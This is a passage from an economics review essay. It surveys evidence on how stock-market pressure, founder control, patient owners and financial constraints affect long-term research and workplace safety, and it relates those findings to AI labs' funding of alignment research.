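Companies can influence whether they meet analysts' forecasts, so this comparison isn't a natural experiment. In *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, Shore (2023) studied forecast changes that companies don't control. When brokerage firms merge, the analysts covering a company change, and the forecast changes too because some analysts are habitually more optimistic than others. Shore found that companies' earnings rose and fell one-for-one with these arbitrary changes, so the pressure does affect earnings. However, the companies responded mainly through accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs in a different period from the cash. A company can reach its target this way without firing researchers.

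Shore's finding seems to conflict with the survey, in which executives said they would rather cut real spending than adjust the accounts. Perhaps they were more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. Either way, a company can be under strong pressure to meet a financial target without cutting its research.

### Do listed companies invest less?

If the stock market discourages long-term spending, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) tested this using private American companies' accounts from 2001 to 2011. It paired listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies increased their fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed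 ones.

Jensen's theory would predict that private companies waste money. Asker and colleagues tested this by checking whether investment followed opportunity, which they measured by sales growth. Private companies' investment responded about four times as strongly as public companies' did. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, and it disappeared where they don't react at all. This is probably the study's best evidence that short-termism is responsible, because there is no obvious reason why general laziness or waste would vary with how share prices react to earnings.

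However, the study has no data on research spending. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) does, and it found nearly the opposite. It used tax returns representative of all American corporations. Listed and private companies invested about the same amount in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than private companies that otherwise looked similar. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), followed companies that changed status. Research made up a larger share of their investment after they listed and a smaller share after they went private.

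Companies choose when to list, which could distort both comparisons. Asker and colleagues used the supply of start-up funding in different states and years as an instrument, and their results held up. Feldman and colleagues compared companies that looked alike in the tax data, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a company about to expand its research may list to pay for it. Almazan, Swem and colleagues (2025) found that American companies with a greater need for outside capital are more likely to go public, and that they invest more afterward. If companies do list to fund research, some of the extra research at listed companies is the reason they listed, and the comparison makes the stock market's effect look better than it is.

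The need for capital can also put private companies at a disadvantage, even if they are patient. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* looks at natural gas producers, which need a lot of money to exploit some kinds of deposit. Private producers drilled more when a cheap opportunity came up. When an expensive one did, they sold it to listed companies because they couldn't pay for the wells.

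Bernstein's findings and those of Feldman and colleagues could both be right. Bernstein found that patents had less influence on later inventions, but their number did not fall. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, which covers 1997 to 2008, similarly found that private companies' patents were broader and more exploratory, while listed companies built more on existing knowledge. It identifies the market's shorter investment horizon as a key reason. Listed companies may therefore well do more research than private ones, but on less risky projects. This fits Manso's theory, in which short deadlines discourage uncertain projects but not familiar ones.

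### Drugs that take too long to test

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses cancer research to study long projects directly. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would die within a year, but it takes much longer if most would survive for a decade. Some cancer drugs are therefore long-term investments and others aren't, for reasons unrelated to the company developing them.

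Budish and colleagues matched clinical trial records going back to 1973 with survival rates for cancers by type and stage. Companies ran far more trials on advanced cancers than on early ones, and very few on prevention. Where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer trials. The pattern was weaker for publicly funded trials and for blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as blood tests, so a drug for long-lived patients doesn't need a long trial. These differences suggest that the pattern isn't only due to companies preferring to treat the sickest patients or early cancers being scientifically harder. Budish and colleagues estimated that the missing research led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

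Short-termism is only one possible reason companies favor drugs that are quicker to test. A patent lasts twenty years, and companies usually apply for it before trials begin, so a drug that takes five years to test has fifteen years of protected sales left, while one that takes fifteen years has five. Even an owner who doesn't mind waiting would prefer the first drug. Budish and colleagues couldn't fully separate impatience from this loss of sales. The two have different remedies, since patient investors would help with impatience but wouldn't extend the patent.

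The blood cancer example suggests another remedy, finding an early measurement that predicts the eventual result. This would also help safety researchers, since a company can more easily justify work that shows progress within a year. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that a lab rewarded for a poor measure of safety would improve that measure and neglect other aspects of safety.

### Whether markets are short-sighted

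Many economists doubt that stock-market pressure seriously reduces long-term investment. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), pointed out that critics have called companies too short-term since around 1980. If companies had been neglecting good long-term projects for that long, their profits should have suffered by now, but American corporate profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Venture capitalists should also have earned very high returns by funding the projects that listed companies passed over, but since the late 1990s their average returns have not been much better than the stock market's.

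Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, made a related argument in *Missing the Target* (2022). Research spending in the United States has grown relative to the economy, which is hard to explain if the stock market punishes such spending. Investors also gave companies such as Amazon very high valuations long before they made much profit. Roe thinks people often blame short-termism for problems that selfishness causes. A company that pollutes a river may be planning decades ahead for its own profits while ignoring the harm to others.

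These are good reasons to doubt that the stock market is ruining American business, but they are weaker evidence about work that mainly benefits outsiders, as Terry's study shows. Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to the data. In the model, pressure to meet targets increases the value of the average company by about 1% because it stops managers from wasting money, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023). This is Jensen's argument for discipline. But the pressure also reduces research that other companies would have learned from, which lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%. Kaplan's test wouldn't detect this, since profits can stay high while the public loses.

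If an economy grew by 1.95% a year instead of 2%, it would be about 2.4% smaller after fifty years than it otherwise would have been. The growth figure depends on Terry's model being right about how much companies learn from each other. Still, the example shows that cutting research can benefit a company's shareholders while harming everyone else.

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found that American companies produced more innovation, measured by patents and their citations, when institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned more of their shares. To check whether these were just better companies, the economists used membership of the S&P 500 index as an instrument for institutional ownership, because many funds buy the shares in an index, and the effect remained. They also found that chief executives were less likely to lose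 their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. Their explanation is that a large owner has a reason to find out whether a bad year was due to bad management or bad luck, and a manager who expects to be judged fairly can take more risks.

That result contradicts the simple idea that outside investors are bad for long-term research. It is consistent with Bernstein's view that managers worry about their careers, but it suggests that having better-informed shareholders might help as much as having fewer. Not every institutional shareholder helps, though, since Asker and colleagues found that investment responded especially weakly to opportunities in companies whose institutional owners buy and sell shares quickly.

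Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) tested the role of information more directly. They used regulatory filings to measure how long companies' projects take, and compared this with how informative investors' forecasts were at different horizons. Companies with long projects invested more when long-range forecasts were better. The effect was stronger for managers with more reason to care about the current share price. This suggests that even a manager who cares only about the current share price will fund a ten-year project if investors can already judge its value.

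Some companies avoid the fall in innovation. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, summarised *Innovation Imprinting* (2022), in which Simone Wies, Christine Moorman and Rajesh Chandy studied 207 consumer-goods companies that listed over a thirty-year period. About 70% of IPOs lead to a slump in risky innovation. The companies that avoided it had prioritised breakthrough products in the years before they listed. Wies and colleagues argue that this created lasting habits and attracted shareholders who were comfortable with risk, though these companies may simply have been better at inventing things. If Wies and colleagues are right, a lab that lists with an established safety programme might keep it, because investors who dislike the expense would invest elsewhere.

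### How much of this applies to safety research

These studies mostly measure things that a company can profit from later, such as patents and new factories. The private companies that Asker and colleagues studied may invest more because their owners expect to keep the proceeds. Those owners would not necessarily pay for alignment research, since most of its benefit goes to other people.

The evidence on cuts probably applies better to safety research. Safety research is hard for outsiders to see, as Stein's theory requires, and a lab may find it easier to postpone than most other research because no product depends on it. I therefore expect pressure to harm alignment research more than it harms the average research project, and relief from pressure to help it less.

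The listed companies in Bernstein's study could also partly replace their own inventors by buying start-ups with good patents. Investors funded those start-ups in the hope that someone would buy them. An AI lab can use safety methods that outsiders publish, and can hire those outsiders, but there is less of a market to fund their work. Losing experienced safety staff could therefore matter more for an AI lab than losing inventors did for Bernstein's companies. This could happen even without shareholder pressure, if safety researchers become rich in an IPO and leave to work elsewhere.

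AI labs also differ from the companies in these studies. In a survey that Asker and colleagues cite, 94% of the larger private companies in America had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder usually ran the business. A lab that has raised billions from venture capitalists is private but much less closely held. The listed companies in their matched sample were mostly small, and the largest tenth of all listed companies responded more strongly to investment opportunities than the private companies did. Bernstein's estimate applies to companies that poor market conditions could deter from listing, but the biggest labs may need money from the stock market so badly that they would list in almost any conditions.

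The gas producers are a useful comparison because of their need for money. An insulated lab with a small budget might be willing to wait ten years for a safety result but unable to afford the computing power for the experiment. *The Effects of Public and Private Equity Markets on Firm Behavior*, a review of this literature, describes the same trade-off for companies in general: private ones are better suited to risky long-term projects, but they pay more for capital, which limits their growth.

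Safety research has no good equivalent of a patent citation. Bernstein could use citations to see that research had become less original even though the number of patents stayed the same. A lab that goes public could likewise keep its safety team at the same size while moving it from open-ended research to problems that customers complain about. Outsiders would not see the change in its headcount or research budget and would have to read the research itself.

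## Studies of founder control, patient owners and tolerant funders

A stock-market listing gives outside investors more power over a company, and insulation reduces that power. The two may not have opposite effects, though, because a listing also brings in money and lets staff sell their shares. Economists have studied insulation in companies whose founders hold most of the votes, under laws that protected managers from takeovers, and among owners and funders who agreed to wait for results. These studies rarely measure anything like safety spending, but they show how leaders use a company's money when investors have less say.

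### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Dual-class shares separate control of a company from ownership of its profits, which allowed Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, to study how each affects a company's market value. American companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. A founder with many votes and few shares can spend the company's money freely while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

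Companies with dual-class shares differ from others in many ways. In the 1990s, for example, they were often family businesses or media groups. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, including whether a company carried a person's name. In their review *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) doubt that this works, because a company named after a person usually still has a founder or family involved, which can affect its value directly. With the instruments, the harm from extra votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the benefit from ownership mostly kept it. So the evidence that founders' votes reduce value is weak, and the evidence that founders' stakes raise it is somewhat better.

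Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) that looked more directly at how about 500 dual-class companies used their money, which market value doesn't show. In companies where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of ownership by more, chief executives earned more, investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and each extra dollar of cash the company held was worth less to ordinary shareholders. Jensen's theory of spare cash predicts all of this. But these are correlations, and the study evaluates companies from the shareholders' point of view.

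Other controlling shareholders used their freedom to invest. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012), also in Adams and Ferreira's review, studied 142 established companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Founding families owned most of many of these companies. A family with its whole fortune in one company has good reason to avoid risk, and the switch allowed it to sell shares without losing control. Where insiders sold a meaningful amount of their shares, the companies invested more, took more risk and became more profitable relative to their industries.

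### Benefits that may fade with age

Founder control may help a young company more than an old one. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones that listed between 1980 and 2019. In the year of listing, the dual-class companies had a 14% higher average Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. The advantage shrank and became a discount after about seven to nine years. Among companies whose founders still had a top job, the initial advantage was concentrated in those with younger founders.

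Cremers and colleagues warn that companies choose their share structure. A founder whose company is in high demand can insist on extra votes, and that demand may later fade for unrelated reasons. Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long* (2019) found a similar decline in value. It also found that as companies matured, the number of patents fell 27% more at dual-class companies than at single-class ones, which suggests that founder control eventually stops helping research.

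A newer paper that replaces theirs, *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about patents. It follows companies that changed their share structure after listing, comparing 186 that introduced dual-class shares with companies that kept a single class, and 224 that abolished dual-class shares with companies that kept them. Before the changes, each group's value and patents had moved in parallel with those of its comparison group.

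| Change in structure | Market value | Patent citations |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders gain extra votes | Rises at once, but the gain disappears after about ten years | Rise and stay higher |
| Insiders lose extra votes | Falls, then recovers | Fall and stay lower |

Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year that companies introduced dual-class shares. Much of the increase in citations came from companies that had not previously produced cited patents. Following the same company through a change is better than comparing old companies with young ones. Kim and colleagues also filled in missing patents, because the standard dataset disproportionately leaves out dual-class companies. The added patents may explain part of the reversal.

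They also tried a cleaner comparison. Until 1986 the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies with dual-class shares, while two rival exchanges allowed them. Takeover threats were growing on all three, so companies that kept a single share class in New York give some idea of how companies that switched on the other exchanges might have done without switching. Value again rose after the switch, by about 0.28, but only 22 companies in this test switched.

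Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which founders work harder if they know that shareholders can't dismiss them later. The cost is that a secure founder gradually diverts more of the company's money to personal ends. After t years, the diverted fraction of cash flow is

b = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

Here φ is the most that the founder will ever divert, and τ is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. If φ is 30% and τ is 0.1, the founder diverts nothing at first, 12% after five years and 19% after ten. If secure control also makes the founder work hard enough to raise cash flow by 15%, outside shareholders receive more than they otherwise would for almost six years, and less after that. The share price drops below what it would otherwise be before then, because buyers anticipate the lower payouts.

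In the model, "diverting" money includes spending it on any unprofitable project that the founder enjoys. Kim and colleagues mention altruism as one possible source of a founder's private benefits. If an AI lab's founder diverted money to safety research, the entrenchment that hurts shareholders would also increase safety spending over time.

Founder control may also matter more when funding is scarce. In *Dual‐class share structure and innovation*, Baran, Forst and Via (2023) found that companies whose insiders had disproportionate control produced more and better patents. The benefit was concentrated in companies that had trouble raising money and in highly competitive industries, and many AI labs fit both descriptions. *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018), an earlier summary of the research, reports that executives at dual-class companies also filed more patents under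 their own names. This suggests they were personally involved in research, since the law requires a named inventor to have contributed to the invention.

Baran and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared within ten years of listing, but Kim and colleagues found that it lasted. One study compares matched companies and the other follows companies that switched, so they may measure different things. Neither study shows what a founder does with research that produces no patents.

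Extra votes may also protect founders' jobs less than critics assume. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than others. They cite a study of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, where chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at a rate of 7.0% a year, compared with 7.6% at similar single-class companies. However, a founder can step down as chief executive and keep the votes. Dual-class shares also make a company harder to buy, and the single-class companies in that study were twice as likely to change owners.

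### The argument over time limits

If the benefits of founder control fade over time, that control could be set to expire. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, proposed ending dual-class structures after ten or fifteen years unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. Their examples include Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom at 93, while a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. They also cite Snap, whose founders were in their twenties when it went public and could keep control for fifty years.

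Founders are unlikely to give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and values control at $50 million. If moving to one vote per share would make the company worth $300 million more, the founder would gain only $30 million and would therefore refuse. Kim and Michaely found that only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed from 1994 to 2015 had switched to a single class. About two thirds of dual-class companies had a clause that could end the arrangement, but most of these clauses depended on insiders selling or transferring shares, which insiders can avoid. Only about 6% had a time limit.

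Defenders of founder control dispute the evidence. *What's the Problem with Dual Class Stock* (2019), a reply to Bebchuk and Kastiel, cites research in which dual-class companies outperformed others for at least a decade. The difference could partly reflect which companies use the structure, since many are successful technology companies. *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) argues more generally that the structure that best protects shareholders may not suit every company.

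Time limits on founder control could also weaken the founder's motivation from the start. In Kim and colleagues' model, a founder who expects to lose control in ten years puts in less effort now. Consistent with this, they found that company value fell when companies without time limits abolished their dual-class shares, but didn't noticeably change when companies with time limits did so. Liang, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, reports that companies with clauses ending founder control performed better after listing, especially if control ended when the founder died, became incapacitated or left. These companies also produced more innovation, but of lower quality. Their better performance is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' findings, although companies that volunteer for a time limit may be better run anyway.

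Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, found that banning dual-class shares lowered research output, profitability and company value in the long run. Adams and Ferreira report that when Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, share prices dipped slightly at companies that had used them since their founding and rose at companies that had adopted them later. Investors may have thought founders needed protection more than established managers did.

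### Managers protected from takeovers

Some laws have insulated managers who had not sought protection, which creates a natural experiment. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed "business combination" laws. Under these laws, a hostile bidder who bought a large stake in a company could not merge with it or sell its assets for several years without the board's approval. This made debt-financed takeovers much less attractive, because bidders often planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company.

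Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from a takeover. Each law applies to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, even if they operate elsewhere. Of two factories in Ohio, one may therefore belong to a company covered by a new law and the other to a company that is not. A recession in Ohio affects both factories, but only one has newly protected managers. Comparing many such factories before and after the laws separates the effect of protection from the effect of local economic conditions.

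Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. They seemed to prefer avoiding difficult decisions, hence the "quiet life" of the title, whereas Jensen's theory had led many economists to expect that managers without discipline would build empires. AI lab leaders who behaved this way might keep an existing safety team through a bad year but avoid the effort of expanding it.

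Later research raised serious doubts about the experiment. In *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, Catan and Kahan (2016) argued that the laws added little because boards already had a stronger defence, the "poison pill". It dilutes a hostile bidder's stake by letting every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount. If the pill already protected managers, the laws can't have changed their behaviour much.

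Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, added that the laws' effect depended on court rulings, other state laws and each company's existing defences. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so their protection wasn't accidental. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these complications, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially. The quiet life is still a plausible explanation of how some managers behave, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it first seemed.

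Competition may limit how complacent managers become when they are protected from takeovers. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that anti-takeover laws reduced profits only in industries with little competition. A lab in a close race may therefore be less likely to become complacent, though it also has less room for safety work that slows it down.

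Research may not rise or fall steadily with takeover pressure. *Corporate Governance and Innovation* found that innovation was highest when takeover pressure was either very weak or very strong, and lowest in between. If so, a partly insulated company could innovate less than one with no protection. The study relies on the same state laws, so many of the same doubts apply to it.

### Owners who can wait

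Some owners are patient because their own rules make selling difficult. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. A founder usually sets up the foundation and gives it enough shares or votes to control the business permanently. The foundation has no owners to demand a payout. This arrangement is one of the closest established counterparts to OpenAI's original plan to have a non-profit control a company.

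*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their companies for much longer than other owners did, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies also had better reputations, paid employees more and kept them longer.

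Founders rarely give a failing business to a foundation, so some of this stability may come from companies that were already healthy when foundations received them. The companies' caution could also be a problem for an AI lab. A foundation that wants to keep control has to limit how many voting shares the company sells, and these companies avoid heavy borrowing. They therefore have to fund growth mainly from profits, which is possible for a brewery but not for a lab that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips before it earns a profit.

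Private equity is a much less patient form of ownership, yet it doesn't seem to have damaged research. In a leveraged buyout, a fund buys a company largely with borrowed money, supervises it closely and usually aims to sell it within several years. The company no longer faces pressure from the stock market, but it takes on debt and a deadline. In *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg (2011) studied patents from companies in 472 such buyouts. Patents filed after a buyout were cited more often than those filed before it, and the research was no less fundamental. The companies also concentrated their patents in the areas that mattered most to them.

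The funds may have picked companies whose research was already improving, and patents don't measure a buyout's effect on workplace injuries, which economists have studied separately. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that long-term research needs patient owners. An owner with a controlling stake can find out which projects are promising, but can also cut projects outside the company's main business. Whether a lab's safety research survived would depend on whether the new owner considered it part of the lab's main business.

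A typical venture capital fund lasts about ten years, after which it has to return money to its investors. Barrot (2017), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, compared funds with different amounts of time left. Those with longer horizons chose younger companies, which went on to add more patents than companies backed by funds nearer their end. Part of this difference comes from the choice of company, since a fund with three years left has little reason to back a project that needs eight.

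For a lab without a product, the age of its investors' funds may matter as much as the amount they invest. A ten-year fund that invests in its first year can wait nine years for a return, but one that invests in its seventh can wait only three, unless it persuades its own investors to extend the fund. Two labs that raise the same amount at the same valuation could therefore face very different pressure a few years later.

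### Funders who tolerate failure

A patient owner may still punish failure. In Manso's theory, the best contract tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this idea in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing biologists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports researchers for at least five years, lets them change direction and is forgiving at the first review. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, usually pays for a specific project over a shorter period and is less likely to renew a grant if the project fails.

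Because the institute chooses outstanding scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of its investigators with government-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators, and examined how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved into newer topics and published more papers that flopped, as one would expect from people taking more risks.

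The comparison still can't isolate the effect of tolerance for failure, because the institute's investigators also receive generous funding and a prestigious title, which can attract better students. The institute may also select scientists whose promise doesn't yet show in their publication records. But money alone doesn't easily explain the change in the direction of research, since a scientist could have spent it on more of the same work.

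Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, found a similar pattern in business. They measured a venture capital firm's tolerance by how long it typically kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Among start-ups that later went public, those with more tolerant investors had more patents, with more citations. The effect was larger for companies with a high risk of failure.

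Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors had simply picked more inventive companies, and concluded that this didn't explain the result. However, their sample includes only start-ups that did well enough to go public, so it provides little evidence about the cost of supporting the others. They also found that investors became less tolerant when they were short of capital or worried about their own reputations. A lab's insulation can therefore weaken because of its funders' problems, even if the lab is doing well.

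These studies are the best support for the idea that insulation could improve alignment research, much of which is also uncertain and slow. But the institute selected scientists to do science and judged them on it. A lab that gave its staff five years without sales targets but judged them on capabilities would reproduce only part of that arrangement.

### Do controllers just get more of what they want?

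Many of these results fit the idea that insulation lets the people in control do more of what they already want. Scientists with a record of original work did more original work. Managers of established manufacturers kept old factories open and paid their staff more. Young founders with new ideas seem to have made good use of their extra votes, at least for a while.

The idea is hard to test because researchers usually infer what controllers wanted from what they did. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers liked a quiet life because their factories changed little when they were protected from takeovers. If the managers had expanded their companies instead, the same reasoning would have implied that they wanted to expand. A proper test would measure people's priorities before they were insulated from outside pressure. For an AI lab, that could mean looking at how its founders divided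 money between safety and capabilities in their previous jobs.

The studies conflict most clearly on innovation. Kim and colleagues found that giving insiders more votes led to more influential patents, while the takeover laws seemed to make managers less enterprising. One possible explanation is that the companies in Kim's study chose insulation, usually with their shareholders' approval, while state legislatures imposed it on most of the companies covered by the takeover laws. Whether insulation helps or hurts may depend on whether a company's leaders have a use for it.

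If so, the two kinds of study apply to different situations in AI. The founders of a lab with no products chose insulation, so studies of companies that also chose it are a better guide to how that lab will behave. Those studies are a poor guide to what would happen if a government or a rich patron insulated every lab, including those whose leaders have no particular interest in safety.

The buyout results, like the findings on institutional shareholders, suggest that an owner who understands the research may be as useful as one who leaves it alone. For safety research, investors would need to be able to tell good alignment work from bad, which is difficult even for specialists.

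There is also little evidence in these studies that insulated companies do more for people outside the company. The protected manufacturers and the Danish foundation-owned companies both paid their workers more, so some of the money went to people other than shareholders. But managers dealt with those workers every day, which isn't true of the outsiders who benefit most from alignment research.

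## Studies of safety under financial pressure in other industries

Economists have also compared companies' finances with their safety records, including plane accidents, injuries at work, emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors and deaths in nursing homes. These studies are more relevant to AI labs than research on patents is, because accidents often hurt people other than shareholders. But they measure results rather than spending. A factory can become safer because its owner buys better equipment, or because a new manager organises the work better at no extra cost.

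### Airlines

An airline that is short of money can service its planes less often, keep old ones flying or spend less on training. Passengers would avoid it if they knew, but they can't inspect its planes. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether financial pressure makes airlines less safe, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because accidents are expensive and could themselves lower profits in the same year.

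For airlines, a margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Good management could explain both higher profits and fewer accidents, so Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The estimated effect became larger and more precise, with airlines tending to have more accidents after their less profitable years. The effect came mostly from smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely.

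Later research mostly agrees. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* examined 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with qualified directors and stable leadership. That result could again reflect good management. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, found that the safety of US airlines also varies with fuel prices and stock-market volatility, which airlines don't control.

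Peter Madsen, a management professor at BYU, found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline's results were very close to its financial target, and the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that results moved away from the target in either direction. A rushed departure or a postponed repair can help an airline that is slightly short of its target, but not one that is far below it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, but thinks people take risks to reach a goal without realising it.

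Both studies imply that, among airlines already doing well, higher profits go with fewer accidents. But when an airline is recovering from a terrible year, Rose's estimate implies that it gets safer as its profits rise, while Madsen's implies that it gets more dangerous until it passes its target.

### Cash shortages and injuries at work

Companies don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety, which is also a problem for anyone studying AI labs. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) therefore uses official injury records from workplaces of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at a given workplace were about 5.6% higher the following year. This difference is larger than the effect other researchers have estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

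The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time. They didn't regard the debt result as strong evidence of cause and effect either, so they looked at three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The percentages below show the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a company's cash flow.

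| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break of 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% lower | These companies may differ from others in unseen ways |
| Credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due lost | 11.9% higher | Injuries at the affected workplaces were already following a different trend |
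| Oil-price changes, 2002 to 2009 | Oil companies' other businesses gained when the price rose | 8.4% lower | Only 19 companies |

The percentages are approximate because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash companies gained or lost from each event. No single event is very convincing evidence, but the three affected largely different companies, so unrelated errors are unlikely to have skewed all three results in the same direction. The tax break and the oil price also had larger effects on companies with more debt.

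Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury also reduced a company's value by about $99,000, though they advise readers to treat the figure with caution. If it is roughly right, some companies may have cut precautions that would have paid for themselves. Precautions are easy to cut because their benefits, like those of alignment research, are slow to appear and hard to show. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

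Pressure from lenders can have the same effect. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders gain more say over how it operates, and they often want lower costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that this pressure makes workplaces less safe for rank-and-file employees.

More revenue does not always improve safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that a single mine can hardly influence. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety, but it also loses more revenue for every hour it stops for repairs or training. On balance, higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more violations of safety rules. When a mine's cash increased without a rise in metal prices, injuries fell.

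That result separates the effect of being short of money from the effect of having a strong reason to hurry, which most of the other studies combine. Both harm safety. A popular product gives an AI lab more money and more reason to hurry, so its effect on safety could go either way. A large investment in a lab with no product is more like extra cash for a mine when metal prices haven't moved, because it adds money without adding much reason to hurry, unless the investors expect the lab to win a race.

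### Injuries and the stock market

Companies about to miss a profit forecast can save money by cutting research, and they seem to cut safety as well. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries and illnesses at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their article for a wider audience, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), puts the difference at 5% to 15%, based on records from 868 companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at others.

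Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone. As in Terry's study of research cuts, other differences between the companies could explain part of the result. For example, busy factories have more injuries, and a rush of orders could lift a company just over its target. If that were the explanation, companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had even more injuries, but they had fewer. Madsen found a similar pattern, with the most danger close to the target.

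The same analysts can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions are weak and corporate governance is poor. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts give managers a reason to prevent injuries by asking about them, but may discourage prevention if they ask only about profit.

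Stock-market ownership may harm safety more when the previous owners had ties to the people at risk. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got worse under listed companies, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. Listing could instead have improved safety. As Gilje and Wittry explained for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021), an accident could cost a listed company more than a private one, because a listed company has to disclose more and faces more pressure from shareholders and politicians. The trade-off between safety and productivity was sharpest where the former private owner had strong ties to the local community. Those owners may have cared about miners' safety for reasons unrelated to profit. If so, the result is consistent with Jensen's view that an insulated company follows the tastes of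 whoever controls it.

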